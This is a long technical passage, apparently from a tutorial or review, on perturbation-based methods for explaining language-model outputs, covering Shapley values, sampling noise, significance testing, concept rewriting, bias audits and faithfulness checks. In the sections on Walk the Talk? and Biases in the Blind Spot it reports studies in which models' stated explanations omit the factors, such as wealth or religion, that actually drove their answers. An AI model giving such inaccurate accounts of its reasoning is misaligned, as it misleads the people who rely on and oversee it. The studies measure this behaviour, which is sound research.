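For $n$ features, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks. That is 294 to 1,178 model calls for 30 sentences and about 4,900 to 19,700 for 300 words. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the calls, and its $R^2$ was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear fit. Removing the features ProxySPEX selected changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those the linear fit selected.

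The method can miss interactions between features that have no separate effects. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and splitting on only one member of such a pair doesn't improve the fit. Boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller interactions. The evidence that real interactions have the structure that helps trees find them comes from a small classifier and an image–text model, so the finding may not hold as well for large text generators. An analyst can check the trees by comparing their predictions with the language model's outputs on masks that weren't used to train the trees.

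### Choosing a score

Leave-one-out is the right score for finding out what would happen after a particular edit, because it measures that edit directly. If an edit changes several parts of the text, the analyst should make all the changes together rather than add up separate scores.

Shapley values work well for dividing credit, for example among five reports that a model used to write an answer. With five features, computing exact values takes only 32 model calls. Reports that repeat the same information should count as one feature, since otherwise each copy gets only part of the credit.

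To look for combinations, the analyst can start from the leave-one-out results. Each pair then takes only one more call, in which both features are absent:

$$I_{ij} = f(\text{all}) - f(\text{without } i) - f(\text{without } j) + f(\text{without both})$$

For "not bad", this is $1 - (-2) - (-0.5) + 0 = 3.5$. Testing all 435 pairs of thirty sentences takes 466 calls, including the original leave-one-out run. Testing only the pairs among the ten highest-ranked sentences adds 45 calls to that run but would miss the repeated salary.

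ProxySPEX is a better choice when larger combinations are likely or there are too many pairs to test. The shapiq library includes it, but by default considers interactions between at most two features, so the user has to raise this limit to find larger ones. With any method, removing the features of each important combination separately and together is a worthwhile check of whether the interaction appears in the model's own outputs and not only in the fitted approximation.

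## Separating a real effect from random variation in the output

Suppose a bank's language model approves an application 62% of the time when the letter mentions a "permanent" job, and 50% of the time without that word. If an analyst samples one answer to each version, the decisions will differ 50% of the time. But two answers to the letter that includes the word will also differ 47% of the time ($2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38$), so a single pair of answers gives almost no evidence about the word's effect.

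If the model answers with one word and the service returns that word's log-probability, a single call gives the 62% directly and avoids most of this problem. Repeated sampling is necessary when the model writes out its reasoning first, or when the score being explained is a label or a similarity.

### Three sources of variation

Drawing more answers to the same two prompts reduces the variation that comes from sampling, but not the variation that comes from the choice of replacement. A thousand answers to a letter with "secure" instead of "permanent" measure the effect of that swap very precisely, but they don't show what another swap would do.

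LIME and sampled Shapley values add another source of random variation because they choose their perturbations at random, so their scores can vary even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. In the "not bad" example, the Shapley value of "bad" is −0.25, but an average over ten random orders has a standard error of 0.55 and comes out positive 38% of the time. Running each order forwards and backwards, as SHAP's permutation explainer does, eliminates the error in this case. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants of LIME that aim to make its explanations more stable.

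### What temperature zero does and doesn't remove

Setting the temperature to zero amounts to greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. Small numerical differences remain because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order in which numbers are added changes between calls because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order depends on the batch size. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control how busy the server is. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), rounding can decide which token the model picks when the two most probable tokens have nearly equal scores.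 The rest of the answer may then be different. The OpenAI forum thread *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt in Thinking Machines Lab's test produced 80 different answers, but only one after the company made the calculations independent of batch size.

Rounding differences have more chances to change the output in long answers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in the first few tokens a reasoning model generates can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

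Log-probabilities also vary between calls. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside different sets of other prompts on four open models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less, so close decisions are most exposed to this noise. An analyst can measure it by sending the unchanged prompt several times and recording how much the score changes.

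Some models, such as GPT-5, have no adjustable temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore repeated a task with GPT-5 three times. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, which hid variation in the results for individual requirements. Only 33 of the 43 requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

Even without rounding errors, testing at temperature zero can misrepresent a system that normally samples. It turns a fall in the probability of approval from 51% to 49% into a complete reversal, and it hides large changes that leave the most likely label the same.

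### How many answers are enough

The standard test for two approval rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, based on $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, divides their difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the approval rate in all the answers together. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the word had no effect. For observed rates of 62% and 50%:

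| Answers per prompt | Standard error | $z$ | p-value | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 1.7 | 0.09 | −2 to 26 points |
| 400 | 0.035 | 3.4 | 0.0006 | 5 to 19 points |

With 100 answers each, a difference of 12 percentage points could easily be chance. With 400, it is very unlikely to be.

Testing many words makes false alarms more likely. If twenty words have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The result with 400 answers is still significant at this threshold. Testing all twenty words this way takes 400 answers to the original letter and 400 to each altered one, or 8,400 model calls.

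Even 8,400 calls may not be enough, because the observed rates vary around the true ones. If the true rates are 62% and 50%, an experiment of this size passes the 0.0025 threshold only about 65% of the time. All twenty comparisons use the answers to the original letter, so the analyst can improve this without extra calls by collecting more answers to the original and fewer to each altered letter. With 1,540 answers to the original and 343 to each altered letter, the total is still 8,400, but the chance of detecting the effect rises to about 85%.

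Selecting the words with the largest measured effects also leads to the winner's curse, meaning that those effects are probably overestimates. If none of the twenty words has any effect and each prompt gets 100 answers, the word that seems to lower approval the most will still show a drop of about 9 points on average.

A two-stage test avoids this bias and takes fewer calls. The analyst first collects 100 answers to each of the 21 letters, then picks the five words with the largest effects and collects 500 new answers for each of them and for the original letter. The final test uses only the new answers, with a threshold of $0.05/5 = 0.01$. The two stages take 5,100 calls in total. A real 12-point effect will usually reach the second stage, where it has about an 89% chance of passing.

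### Testing a word against many replacements

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, address the choice of replacement. A second model draws $K$ replacements for a word, and the classifier scores each altered text. If the classifier's original score was high, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of altered texts that score at least as high}}{K + 1}$$

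Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the p-value from being exactly zero, which no finite number of replacements could justify. With 100 replacements, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 replacements.

Because this is slow, Burns and colleagues also propose a faster test that needs only one or two replacements per word. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the words the test selects. They applied it to a BERT classifier with 1,000 film reviews containing 95,518 words and set the limit at 15%. The test selected roughly 3,800 words (about 4%), of which about 570 could be false findings. The guarantee requires independent features, and words are not independent, but the false discovery rate stayed below the limit in most of their simulations.

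Both tests treat the classifier's score as exact. For a language model that samples its answers, the analyst can draw a new replacement for each answer instead of using one replacement 400 times. The 50% is then an average over both replacements and sampled answers, and the test for two approval rates still applies. This requires no extra calls to the model being explained, but it doesn't show which replacements caused the difference.

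### Comparing longer answers

Treatment advice and summaries have no approval rate to compare. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes collecting several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then comparing their embeddings. This gives one set of similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and another between answers to the original prompt and answers to the altered one. If the change had no effect, the two sets should look alike.

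The 2024 version calculates p-values as if the similarities were interchangeable between the two sets, which is wrong because each answer contributes to many pairs. For example, 40 answers per prompt produce 2,380 similarities from only 80 answers, and one unusual answer affects dozens of them. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), by the same researchers, corrects this by shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating the similarities each time. If the change has no effect, all the answers come from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which group an answer is in.

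The result still depends heavily on how the test measures difference. Rauba and colleagues placed instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a child" before a medical question. With their default measure, two of eight roles changed the answers significantly. The count rose to three with two other measures, and to all eight with three versions of energy distance. In a separate comparison, changing the embedding model raised the count from three to eight. Rauba and colleagues describe the significance decisions as consistent across measures, but these counts contradict that. The effect sizes were more stable. "Child" had the largest effect, or tied for it, under every measure and embedding.

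A test may give a low p-value because adding "Act as a doctor" to the prompt changes the answers slightly. Almost any edit alters the probability of some wording, so a sensitive test with enough answers will find a difference. A low p-value is evidence that an effect exists, but the analyst also needs to report its size.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, extend the comparison to every token in a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), works as follows:

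1. A program splits the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
2. GPT-4 suggests a few close substitutes for each, such as "private", "secret" and "classified" for "confidential".
3. The model being explained writes 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each altered one, at temperature 1.
4. An embedding model computes the embedding of every answer.
5. The program calculates the energy distance $E = 2A - B - C$. Here $A$ is the average distance between original and altered answers, $B$ the average distance among the original answers, and $C$ the average among the altered ones.
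6. It shuffles the 80 answers between the two groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an energy distance at least as large as the real one.
7. It averages the distances and the p-values over all substitutes and all places where the token occurs.

One of the test prompts, which describes a 45-year-old man with signs of heart failure, has 70 tokens, 57 of them distinct. With three substitutes per position, DBSA needs 8,400 answers to altered versions of this prompt.

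The energy distance in step 5 is less informative than it seems. Rauba and colleagues chose it partly because it can detect changes beyond the average, but they combine it with cosine distance. If $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the average embeddings of the two groups, after scaling every embedding to length 1, the formula simplifies to

$$E = 2(1-\bar u\cdot\bar v) - (1-\bar u\cdot\bar u) - (1-\bar v\cdot\bar v) = |\bar u - \bar v|^2$$

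The score compares only the averages. If a substitute changed the output from uniformly moderate advice to a mixture of two extremes, the average could stay the same and the score would not reflect the change.

The score is above zero even when nothing has changed, because two random samples almost never have exactly the same average. If answers to the same prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.9, the expected distance between two groups of 40 answers is $2 \times (1-0.9)/40 = 0.005$. Models with more varied answers have a higher baseline, so raw scores are not comparable between models.

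### Why averaging the p-values is a mistake

A valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when there is no effect. The average of three independent p-values does so only $0.15^3/6 = 0.06\%$ of the time. The tests in DBSA are not fully independent, since they can share the original answers, and the true rate depends on how strongly they are related. It can be as high as 10%. An averaged p-value therefore does not have a fixed false positive rate at a given threshold, and is usually far too conservative.

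Averaging p-values can also hide a strong effect. If one substitute has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would give 0.003 and detect the effect. Alternatively, the analyst can average the three energy distances and calculate a single p-value by shuffling all 160 answers among the four groups.

In the heart failure example, none of the five highest-ranked words had an averaged p-value below 0.05. Rauba and colleagues conclude that this result confirms the model's stability, but the averaging makes it likely even if some words matter. The test also uses too few shuffles for a Bonferroni correction. With 57 distinct tokens, the corrected threshold is about 0.0009, while the smallest valid p-value from 500 shuffles is $1/501 \approx 0.002$. Reaching the threshold takes at least 1,139 shuffles, although the extra shuffles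 require no further model calls. The published code also omits the added 1 that Burns and colleagues use, so it can return a p-value of exactly zero.

### Different models or just noise?

Rauba and colleagues used DBSA to compare seven models. Across the 21 pairs of models, the rank correlation between token scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, which was about average. They interpret the low correlations to mean that the models are sensitive to different things.

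Noise could produce the same result, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 57 tokens has a standard error of about 0.13, and 0.14 can't be distinguished from zero. Four of the pairs reached 0.38 or more, so the rankings aren't entirely random. But three of those four involve MagicPrompt, a small model that writes prompts for image generators, and there is no obvious reason why MagicPrompt's sensitivity to a medical note should be closer to Mistral-7B's than GPT-4's is to GPT-3.5's.

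To separate the two explanations, one needs to run DBSA twice on the same model. If the two runs have a rank correlation of $r_1$ for one model and $r_2$ for another, then approximately

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

An observed correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of 0.7 if both models had a repeat correlation of 0.2, but only about 0.16 if both had 0.9. The models would be quite similar in the first case and really different in the second. Rauba and colleagues don't report a repeat run. They show that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilizes as the number of answers grows, but this doesn't measure how well either model's ranking would repeat. That could be checked roughly, without new calls, by splitting each set of 40 answers in half, calculating the scores from each half, and comparing the rankings.

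### Shapley values with random answers

Shapley values should add up to the total change in the output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that they can fail to do so when the program samples a new answer each time the calculation needs the same set of features.

For example, suppose a model always approves a letter containing sentences A and B, always refuses it with only B or with neither, and approves it half of the time with only A. The scores of both sentences depend on the result for A alone, so the program samples that result twice:

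| A alone, sampled for A's score | A alone, sampled for B's score | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approve | Refuse | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Refuse | Approve | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sum should be 1, but it is wrong in half of the cases. It still averages 1 across the four rows, which are equally likely. The scores average 3/4 and 1/4, the correct Shapley values for the approval rates.

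Naudot and colleagues restore the rule by caching the first answer for each set of features and reusing it. Only the first and last rows are then possible, so the sum is always 1. However, caching makes neither score more accurate. A's score is still 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, and B's is still 0 or 1/2. The same holds for any number of features, because each score uses every set exactly once, whether or not the other scores reuse the same answers.

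With ten features, caching reduces the calculation from 10,240 calls to 1,024. An analyst can use the saved calls to sample ten answers for every set and cache their average. The scores then add up, and their variance is a tenth of what it would be with one answer per set.

Naudot and colleagues also prove that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the measured result. This guarantee rarely applies to sampled answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence requires a new answer, which can differ by chance, so the sentence will usually get a nonzero score. Caching a single answer per set doesn't prevent this.

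### A shortcut that breaks the sum

To reduce the number of calls further, Naudot and colleagues test a sliding window. It calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, then averages each feature's values over the windows that contain it. They prove with a small example that the results need not add up, even for a model without any randomness. There are four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The model's score is 1 for $\{a,b\}$, 1 for $\{b,c\}$, 2 for all four together, and 0 for every other set. With windows of two features:

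| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Window, other features absent | Window, other features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $d$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2 | 5/4 | 13/4 |

The published proof gives 5/4 instead of 2. It treats the features outside the window as absent, but the algorithm in the same paper keeps them present, which gives 13/4. The conclusion holds either way. The features $a$ and $c$ play the same role in the model but get different scores, because $a$ is at the edge of the text and appears in only one window.

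If the sum of the scores matters, sampling random orders of the features is a better way to save model calls. In each order, the answer recorded after adding one feature is reused as the starting point for the next, so the intermediate answers cancel in the sum, however noisy they are. If all the orders share the same answers for the empty and the complete text, the scores add up exactly to the measured difference between those two answers. The individual scores can still be badly wrong, so it makes sense to repeat the whole run with new orders and new answers before interpreting the ranking.

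## Measuring the effect of a concept across many texts

A bank that receives thousands of letters may want to know how much its model relies on work experience across all of them. For tabular data, permutation importance and partial dependence measure this by changing the same column in every row. Letters have no column for work experience, and word positions can't serve as columns, because shuffling the seventh word across all the letters would mostly measure the effect of damaging the sentences.

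A concept is a property of a text's meaning or style that is not tied to specific words. A letter can convey the concept of steady employment with "permanent", "for the past twelve years" or "she has never missed a month's pay", so a column that records only whether the word "permanent" appears would miss the other two. To give a concept or a passage its own column, an analyst can put a slot in a template, switch parts of the prompt on and off, or rewrite each text.

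### A slot in a template

Suppose a model reads reference letters and gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Every letter contains the sentence "She has worked in this field for __ years." Writing the numbers 1 to 10 into the slot of one letter and recording the scores gives an individual conditional expectation curve. Averaging the curves over all letters gives partial dependence. For 200 letters, this takes 2,000 calls. Here are hypothetical scores for two letters:

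| Years | Letter for a senior post | Letter for a trainee post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

As in Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the average is almost flat and hides the strong effects in the individual letters.

Permutation importance also needs known outcomes. Suppose the senior candidate has ten years of experience and the trainee has one, and both did well in the job, so each has a target of 1. Both letters score 0.70, and the mean squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Swapping the years of experience between the letters lowers both scores to 0.20 and raises the error to $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the importance is $0.64 - 0.09 = 0.55$.

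Filling a slot can produce impossible letters, just as shuffling a feature can produce impossible rows. For example, "ten years of experience" contradicts "she graduated last summer" elsewhere in the letter. The analyst can remove such details from the template or use only the values that fit each letter. It also makes sense to try several wordings of the sentence, since the curve may depend on them.

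### Prompt components as columns

An analyst can include or leave out parts of many prompts, such as an instruction or a solved example. A column of ones and zeros records whether each part is present, and a regression over many combinations estimates its effect. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) applied this method to the sum "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. Before the sum, they placed one of seven instructions or none, and any subset of ten solved examples, five correct and five wrong. They ran all $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ prompts on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

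The explained score was the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability when the prompt contains only "3+2=". That baseline was 0.38 for Mistral and 0.22 for GPT-OSS. Each coefficient is the average change in the ratio when the prompt includes the component:

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "0+1=1" | −0.033 | 0.538 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
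| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.134 | 0.069 |

All five wrong examples lowered the ratio in both models, but the instructions had stranger effects. According to the coefficients, GPT-OSS gave "5" an average probability of about 0.71 without an instruction and about 0.04 after "Pretend you're a math expert." The model may have begun its reply with something other than the answer, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it became worse at addition.

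The regression explained 72% of the variance for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS, but it fit some prompts badly. For the prompt "3+2=" alone, the ratio is 1 by definition, but the fitted values were 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS value corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73, when the actual probability was 0.22. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained variance to 85% for Mistral and 80% for GPT-OSS. In a separate fit that selected interactions one at a time, most interactions between two wrong examples were positive, so two wrong examples together usually did less harm than expected from their separate effects.

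Lauziere and colleagues regard the close match between their coefficients and Shapley values (correlations of 0.969 and 0.997) as validation of the method. The match shows that two ways of averaging over the same prompts agree. In the "not bad" example, the coefficients and Shapley values agreed perfectly even though the linear fit explained only 35% of the variance. The published p-values are also hard to interpret, because the experiment covered every possible prompt and the remaining errors are mostly interactions, not random noise.

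All 8,192 prompts ask the same question, so the coefficients may not apply to other questions. To measure a component's general effect, the analyst should test fewer components on more texts. Testing all 32 combinations of five components on each of 100 letters takes 3,200 calls.

### Rewriting a text to change one concept

To measure the effect of politeness, someone has to rewrite each letter to be less polite and compare the model's scores for the two versions. Politeness isn't confined to a single slot or sentence that the analyst could remove.

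Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to do this. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews, crowdworkers changed the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or unknown, and kept everything else the same. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change. The table shows how many stars a review gained on average when one aspect changed from negative to positive:

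| Aspect | Ratings by people | Predictions by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT, trained to predict the ratings, ranked the aspects in the same order as people did but seems to have been too sensitive to service and ambiance.

Language models can now do the rewriting. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used them to test whether models' explanations mention the concepts that affect their answers. The test used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question to remove one concept at a time. For BBQ, it also wrote versions that swapped the information about two people. This gave 268 rewrites for BBQ and 314 for MedQA.

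Each tested model answered every version 50 times. Matton and colleagues measured the effect of a concept as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the change. To reduce noise, they estimated all the effects together, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as social identities, have effects of similar size.

One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping at a bake sale, and asks who is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned it. Their tasks had an effect of only 0.03, and the explanations always mentioned them. Across all the questions, the correlations between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it were:

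| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models is uncertain because their 90% intervals overlap widely. On BBQ, the interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

Deleting the mention of a concept may also fail to remove it if other details reveal it. In a question about a young woman with anorexia, deleting the diagnosis had an effect of at most 0.04 on any model. But the question still described how she refused meals and insisted she was fat, so a model could infer the diagnosis. As with the salary that appears twice in a letter, the analyst has to remove all the clues together.

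Matton and colleagues read 50 rewrites from each dataset and found errors in three for BBQ (6%) and five for MedQA (10%). With samples this small, the true rates could easily be twice as high. One rewrite deleted "man" but kept "he". Another was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, but swapped their genders too. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) automates such checks by testing each rewrite for the intended change and for side effects on the other listed concepts, but it can't detect changes to anything that isn't on the list.

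### Rewriting twice

Correcting typos is an example of an unlisted change, since language models tend to do it whatever the instruction. Suppose a polite letter scores 0.80. A language model removes the politeness, and the score falls to 0.60, which gives a naive effect of 0.20. The language model then makes the rewritten letter polite again, but the score rises only to 0.72. Comparing the two rewritten letters gives a corrected effect of $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$. The remaining 0.08 of the naive effect comes from the rewriting itself.

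Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed this correction for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. If $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ is text $y$ rewritten without the concept and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ is the text rewritten with it, the corrected effect for a text that originally has the concept is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

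where $R$ is the score. For a text without the concept, the program adds it first and then removes it. (They call the 0.20 a single-rewrite estimate and use "naive" for comparing different texts with and without the concept.) Adding a concept can have a different effect from removing it, so it makes sense to report the two averages separately.

In a test of the method, typos were added only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should itself have almost no effect on the score. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Over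 the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the number of typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The correction assumes that side effects are the same on average in both directions, and that they add to the concept's effect without interacting with it. A weak restoration violates the first assumption. If the original letter was exceptionally warm and the restored one is only polite, part of the 0.08 is due to politeness, and 0.12 is too low. Side effects can also accumulate. If every rewrite shortens the text by a tenth, the restored letter will be shorter than the one it is compared with. Reading a sample and comparing lengths should reveal both problems. The extra rewriting is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

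### Using a similar text instead

Another option is to find an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and is otherwise similar. In *CEBaB*, a simple version of this matching did better than most of the more elaborate explanation methods.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared matching with rewriting by a language model. They programmed how concepts such as gender, education and work experience depend on one another, and had GPT-4o write CVs, interviews with nurses and medical posts from the resulting values. To change a concept, they recalculated everything that depends on it and generated the text again with the same fictional author and outline. They used the resulting change in a model's prediction as the reference effect.

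The best matching method had an average error of 0.34 and put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time. Rewriting had an error of 0.55 and got the order right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing. On *CEBaB*, rewriting did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote the reference texts in *CEBaB*, and language models are good at imitating human edits. In the new test, the matched texts came from the same generator as the reference texts, which favours matching. Matching would not have this advantage on a bank's letters, which may not include a close match.

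### More texts rather than more answers

For an average effect over many letters, one answer to each version is usually enough, because the calls are better spent on additional letters. McNemar's test suits such pairs. It uses only the letters whose two versions led to different decisions. Suppose that out of 1,000 letters, the model approves 60 only in the polite version and 30 only in the impolite one. The effect is 3 percentage points, and

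$$z = \frac{60-30}{\sqrt{60+30}} \approx 3.2,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples, with approval rates of 53% and 50%, would give a p-value of 0.18. Random sampling of the answers also reverses some decisions, but about equally often in each direction.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) applied this test to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. For each task, a language model read 30 of the texts and proposed concepts. It then wrote one version of each text that strengthened the concept and one that removed it. Testing a concept on all the texts took up to 2,500 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application mentioned a minority religion ($p \approx 10^{-6}$). When the two versions in a pair led to different decisions, only 12.4%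 of the responses cited religion as a reason.

The size of an effect can depend on how the rewrite conveys the concept. Some rewrites changed pronouns, while others changed first names or added words such as "male". In Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, the significant gender effects all favoured women and ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points, although some of that range may be due to chance.

### Concepts that change together

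A first name can signal both gender and ethnicity. If an analyst replaces "Greg" with "Lakisha" and the interview rate rises by 11 points, either could be responsible. Separating them takes names for all four combinations. With hypothetical interview rates:

| | Names common among White Americans | Names common among Black Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Women | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The average effect of gender is $(0.04 + 0.06)/2 = 0.05$, and that of ethnicity is $(0.05 + 0.07)/2 = 0.06$. Each cell should contain several names, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

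Subtracting one measured effect from another cannot replace measuring the missing combinations. In a BBQ question about a Black man and a White woman, changing the genders had an effect of 0.51 on GPT-4o, and changing both gender and race had an effect of 1.24. The difference of 0.73 is not the effect of changing race alone, because Kullback–Leibler divergences don't add up in this way.

Other signals are harder to separate from related attributes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, indicated race by adding membership in a college alumni network to résumés. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. They acknowledge that a college can still suggest prestige or academic focus. Morehouse is a men's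 college, so its name also signals gender.

Changing one signal while keeping the others can produce an unusual combination of traits. Arcuschin and colleagues give the example of an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. If the model reacts to the rarity of the combination, the measured effect of religion will include that reaction.

Some concepts also influence other concepts. In the CVs that Toker and colleagues generated, gender affects a candidate's quality only through education, work experience and similar concepts. Changing only the name and pronouns tests whether the model treats men and women with identical careers differently, which is the right comparison for discrimination. Also changing the career in the ways gender would affect it measures how the model's predictions differ between men and women in that simulated population.

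Toker and colleagues used the second kind of change and found that GPT-4o often reacted less to demographic concepts than models trained on the data did. They attribute this to training against bias, but the evidence is mixed because GPT-4o also reacted less to general weakness, which is a medical symptom. In the nurse interviews, it reacted more strongly to race than any of the models trained on the data.

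### Changing the concept inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change a concept in the activations, the numbers passed between layers, instead of in the text. Karvonen and Marks identified activation directions that correspond to race and gender, and moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups' averages along those directions. This reduced differences in interview rates from as much as 12 percentage points to below 2.5. Setting the same components to zero instead left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers, so zero was not a neutral value for that model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of edit move activations outside their normal range. The geometry is the same as with correlated columns. If the normal states fill a circle of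 radius $r$, combining one coordinate from each of two states can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that normal inputs don't use, even when the output looks as expected. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets the strength of an added concept to match its strength in an unedited prompt that already involves it. This keeps the size of the edit realistic, but the added concept may still not fit the rest of the model's state.

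## Checking whether the scores describe the model

Every perturbation method returns scores for any model and any text, whether or not the scores are right. If a bank tells an applicant that their loan was denied because of the word "temporary", it needs evidence that the word had this effect on the model. The explanation is faithful if the word did have this effect, and plausible if "temporary" sounds like a believable reason.

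Researchers often compare importance scores with words that people have marked as important. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this agreement as a proxy for plausibility only, and LIME's newsgroup example shows why. The classifier relied on the header word "Posting", which people looking for signs of atheism in a post would never mark. A faithful explanation has to rank that word highly, which lowers its agreement with human markings, while an explanation that highlighted "God" would agree better but describe the classifier wrongly. Human markings are therefore least useful when a model has a hidden fault. Sun also found that explanations built from pairs of text spans did best on most properties, but that there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, and agreement with human markings.

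### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard tests of faithfulness remove or keep the features that a method ranked highest:

- Deletion removes features one after another, starting at the top of the ranking, and records the explained score after each step. With a good ranking, the score falls quickly.
- Insertion starts from an empty text and adds the features back in the same order. With a good ranking, the score rises quickly.
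- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the top-ranked features. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.

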